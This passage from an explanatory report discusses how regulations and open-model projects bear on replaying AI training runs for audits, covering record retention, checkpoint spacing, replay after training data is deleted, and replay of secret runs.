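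Under the regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the offense or, if the offense continued, from its end. Each formal step in an investigation, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Court proceedings can extend this further. A developer that wanted replay to remain possible throughout would have to keep its records for at least five years and possibly more than ten. It would also need the original type of GPU, unless the run was bitwise reproducible.

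### State laws in the US

California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to report serious incidents. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require developers to keep checkpoints, the order of the data, seeds or training code.

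The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records until five years after the model went out of use. Anyone repeating a test on an earlier version of the model would also need that version's weights, which the bill didn't require developers to keep. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

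Illinois's planned audits would start in 2028. A duty to keep replay records that began the same year would come too late for many of the models in use by then, because they will already have finished training.

Laws on frontier models often apply only above a certain amount of training computation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that enforcement relies on developers' own reports. An auditor could partly check these reports by replaying a few intervals, counting the operations in each, and multiplying the average by the total number of intervals, but this wouldn't reveal a second run the developer kept secret.

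### What open projects publish

Open projects publish more than any of these laws requires. Donaghy and colleagues single out OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia for releasing their data and training recipes together with the weights. They say that someone with enough computing power could use these to train a similar model, but not to recover exactly the same weights. The projects differ in how close an outsider could get:

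| Project | What helps a replay | What stands in the way of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Data in its original order, and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps after the early ones | Ordinary GPU kernels on hardware that is now old |
| OLMo | Optimizer states for many checkpoints, and an index of the examples in each batch | A nondeterministic training setup |
| Marin | Public code and logs, and a training library that its developers describe as deterministic on Google's TPU chips | The need for the same type of TPU and the same software |
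| Apertus | Training code, data recipes and intermediate checkpoints | A layout of up to about 4,000 GPUs |

Marin looks like the best candidate for an exact replay, while an approximate replay is more realistic for Pythia and OLMo. Public checkpoints often contain only the weights, so an outsider should first find out whether the optimizer states are available.

Checkpoint spacing is a smaller obstacle. Pythia's largest model has about 12 billion parameters and trained on 2.1 million tokens per step. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, an average replay covers about 500 steps. This would take around 50 GPU-hours, or $150, at the H100 speed assumed earlier. An auditor could easily afford several such replays to measure how much they differ.

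Publishing a run's seeds doesn't make it replayable either. *TabOmics (2026)* presents models for tables of biological data and comes with the settings and seeds of every training stage. Rerunning the stages doesn't reproduce the released weights, partly because the original GPU runs weren't deterministic. In most stages, the developers also hadn't fixed the seed of Python's hash function, which Gensyn avoided when it shuffled the data for Open-1B. As a result, the recorded seeds aren't enough to regenerate the synthetic tables used for training. Saving the tables would have prevented this second problem.

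Developers keep some useful records private. *Reversible Foundations (2026)* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters. Its developers released the final weights and the training code, but users have to supply their own data. They kept private the logs, checkpoints and session records, which they say show how they produced the model in more detail than the code can. An outsider can therefore follow the same procedure but can't replay the original run. The developers might be able to replay parts of it.

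### Deleted training data

A developer may have to delete some training data after the run, for instance because a person requests erasure under European privacy law or a copyright holder objects. The developer then cannot exactly replay any step that used the deleted data.

As with an undetected hardware error, the damage affects only the intervals in which the model saw that text. If a document appeared at step 41,100, between the checkpoints at steps 41,000 and 42,000, only the states from step 41,100 to 41,999 cannot be reconstructed.

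Deleting many scattered documents does more harm. The dense trillion-parameter model in the cost calculations had about 1,030 intervals. If each document appeared once, deleting 100 documents at random would affect about 95 intervals, and deleting 1,000 would affect about 640.

The developer can reduce the loss by replaying each affected interval before deleting anything and saving the full state just after the step that used the document, so that later replays can start there. The auditor can then regenerate or load every state in the interval and check every transition except the one at that step. For the trillion-parameter model, each extra state would cost $12,000 to store for five years. It would still carry the document's influence, as would the later checkpoints and the released model. Whether the developer may keep any of them is a legal question.

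A dishonest developer could use a deletion to destroy evidence of forbidden data. An independent auditor should therefore run the last replay, or at least watch it, and sign a record of whether the hashes matched.

#### Replay without the deleted records

Another kind of replay leaves the deleted records out. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, uses this to produce the model that training would have reached without them. The developer has to prepare for it by keeping a log during the original run. For every micro-batch, the log holds a record of 32 bytes:

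| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Short tag for the list of examples | 8 |
| Random seed | 8 |
| Learning rate | 4 |
| Number of the optimizer step | 4 |
| Number of examples | 2 |
| Marker for the end of a batch | 2 |
| Checksum, to detect damage to the record | 4 |

A separate file lists the example identifiers in order. For a run with 20,256 micro-batches on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log and the list together took 4.1 MB, while one checkpoint took 11.1 GB. The developer also needs the training data and the checkpoints, so the total storage is far more than 4.1 MB.

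To delete an example, the program goes back to the last checkpoint before the model first saw it. It repeats the training with a dummy text in the example's place and gives the dummy a weight of zero. All other examples stay in their original batches, with the same seeds and learning rates. The program adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, because removing one example from an average over four would change the divisor from four to three and increase the influence of the others by a third. If a whole batch consists of deleted examples, the program skips the update, because Adam can change the model's weights even when the new gradient is zero.

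Abdullah X tested this on Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters and on a Llama model with about 1 billion. Replays without any deletion matched the original runs bit for bit, including the optimizer state. The deletion test compared two further runs, one on the full data with the chosen examples given zero weight and the other on a copy of the data without those examples. On the larger Pythia model, with 5% of the examples deleted, all 2.78 billion weights matched. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both in the same way.

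The tests used one GPU and short runs that continued the training of published models. They don't show that the method works for pretraining on a cluster. Deleting scattered examples also saves almost no computation, because the replay has to start before the earliest one. If m examples are spread at random over a run, the average share to be repeated is about

m/(m + 1)

even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. One example means repeating half the run, and 20 mean repeating 95%. Deleting the 5% from the larger Pythia run took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

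The result is a different model from the one that existed, so an auditor can use it to see what the remaining data would have produced, but not what the original could do at step 41,250. The result also depends on how the remaining examples are batched. When Abdullah X packed them into new, full batches, the smaller Pythia model ended up with different weights.

The list of identifiers can itself compromise privacy, for example if an identifier contains someone's name. Abdullah X suggests replacing the identifiers with codes that only someone with the key can link to a person.

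### Replays of secret runs

Most frontier developers keep their data and weights secret, so a replay has to protect them. One option is for the developer to run the replay while an auditor watches. The auditor picks the interval, and the developer returns the hash of the regenerated state. If it matches a hash that an outsider received during the original run, the developer must have the right weights. But the developer could have stored those weights all along and only pretended to recompute them. The matching hash is therefore enough for an auditor who wants to test the model from step 41,250, but not for one who wants to know whether the declared data produced that model. For that, the public would have to trust that the auditor could tell a real computation from a staged one.

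The auditor can instead run the replay on the developer's machines, using a program the auditor has checked. The EU's rules come closest to this arrangement, because a European Commission regulation lets independent experts evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, staff or funding and any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission may have the provider turn off logs that would track their work. The public can't inspect the data or the weights, so it has to trust the experts' skill and independence. It also has to trust that the developer hasn't tampered with the hardware or drivers, although the auditor could check for this by recomputing a few operations elsewhere.

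A secure enclave, like the protected processors that AFTUNE uses, requires less trust in the people involved. The public instead has to trust the chip's maker and the program inside the enclave, which someone independent still has to examine. The main difficulty is still the size of the protected memory.

Security hardware can also document a run without repeating it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models*, a trusted platform module, a small security chip, links the inputs of a fine-tuning run, used as a stand-in for full training, to its outputs. Such a record could help show which data and software produced a model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue for zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about its training without revealing the data behind it. Neither method can regenerate missing weights, so an auditor who wants to run new tests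 on an earlier model would still need a replay or a stored copy.

### Requirements for reproducible builds

Ordinary software offers a precedent for stricter rules. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical program, so a different hash is a sign of tampering. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems (2026)* argues that trained models lack this property. If an honest rerun would also produce a different hash, a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. The paper's claim holds for most published models but not for all training runs, since the deterministic runs described earlier repeated exactly.

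Current definitions of open AI don't require training runs to be exactly repeatable. According to Hatta, the Open Source AI Definition requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The highest tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires the raw data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. A developer can meet even this standard with a nondeterministic run.

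Hatta proposes seven requirements, to be introduced in stages. The first four would apply to AI in areas such as government procurement, defense and safety-critical medicine:

1. The developer lists every input in machine-readable form, including the exact data and the optimizer state at each checkpoint.
2. Training is deterministic. If this isn't feasible at the model's scale, the developer states a numerical tolerance and a statistical test for it.
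3. The developer specifies the hardware and software, or supplies libraries that give the same results on other systems.
4. Independent organizations repeat the training, or at least run the finished model, and publish the hashes.

The fifth and sixth requirements concern systems that modify themselves, and would come later. Such a system would need a signed log of every change, with every intermediate checkpoint, and each modified version would have to be reproducible. Hatta considers this reproducibility an unsolved research problem. The seventh requirement is that the rules be kept affordable by starting with small models and letting checkers rebuild only a sample of the run.

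The first three requirements would preserve most of what a replay needs but the laws don't require. They don't limit how far apart the checkpoints may be, which determines how much computation each replay takes. To keep developers from abusing the tolerance in the second requirement, a regulator could allow it only for operations that have no deterministic version, and require full checkpoints before and after the steps that use those operations.

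Hatta doubts that most developers could be expected to reproduce a trillion-parameter model in full at 2026 prices. Requiring them only to keep such a run replayable would cost far less. In the earlier example, well-tuned deterministic kernels and five years of checkpoint storage would together add about 7% to the cost of training.
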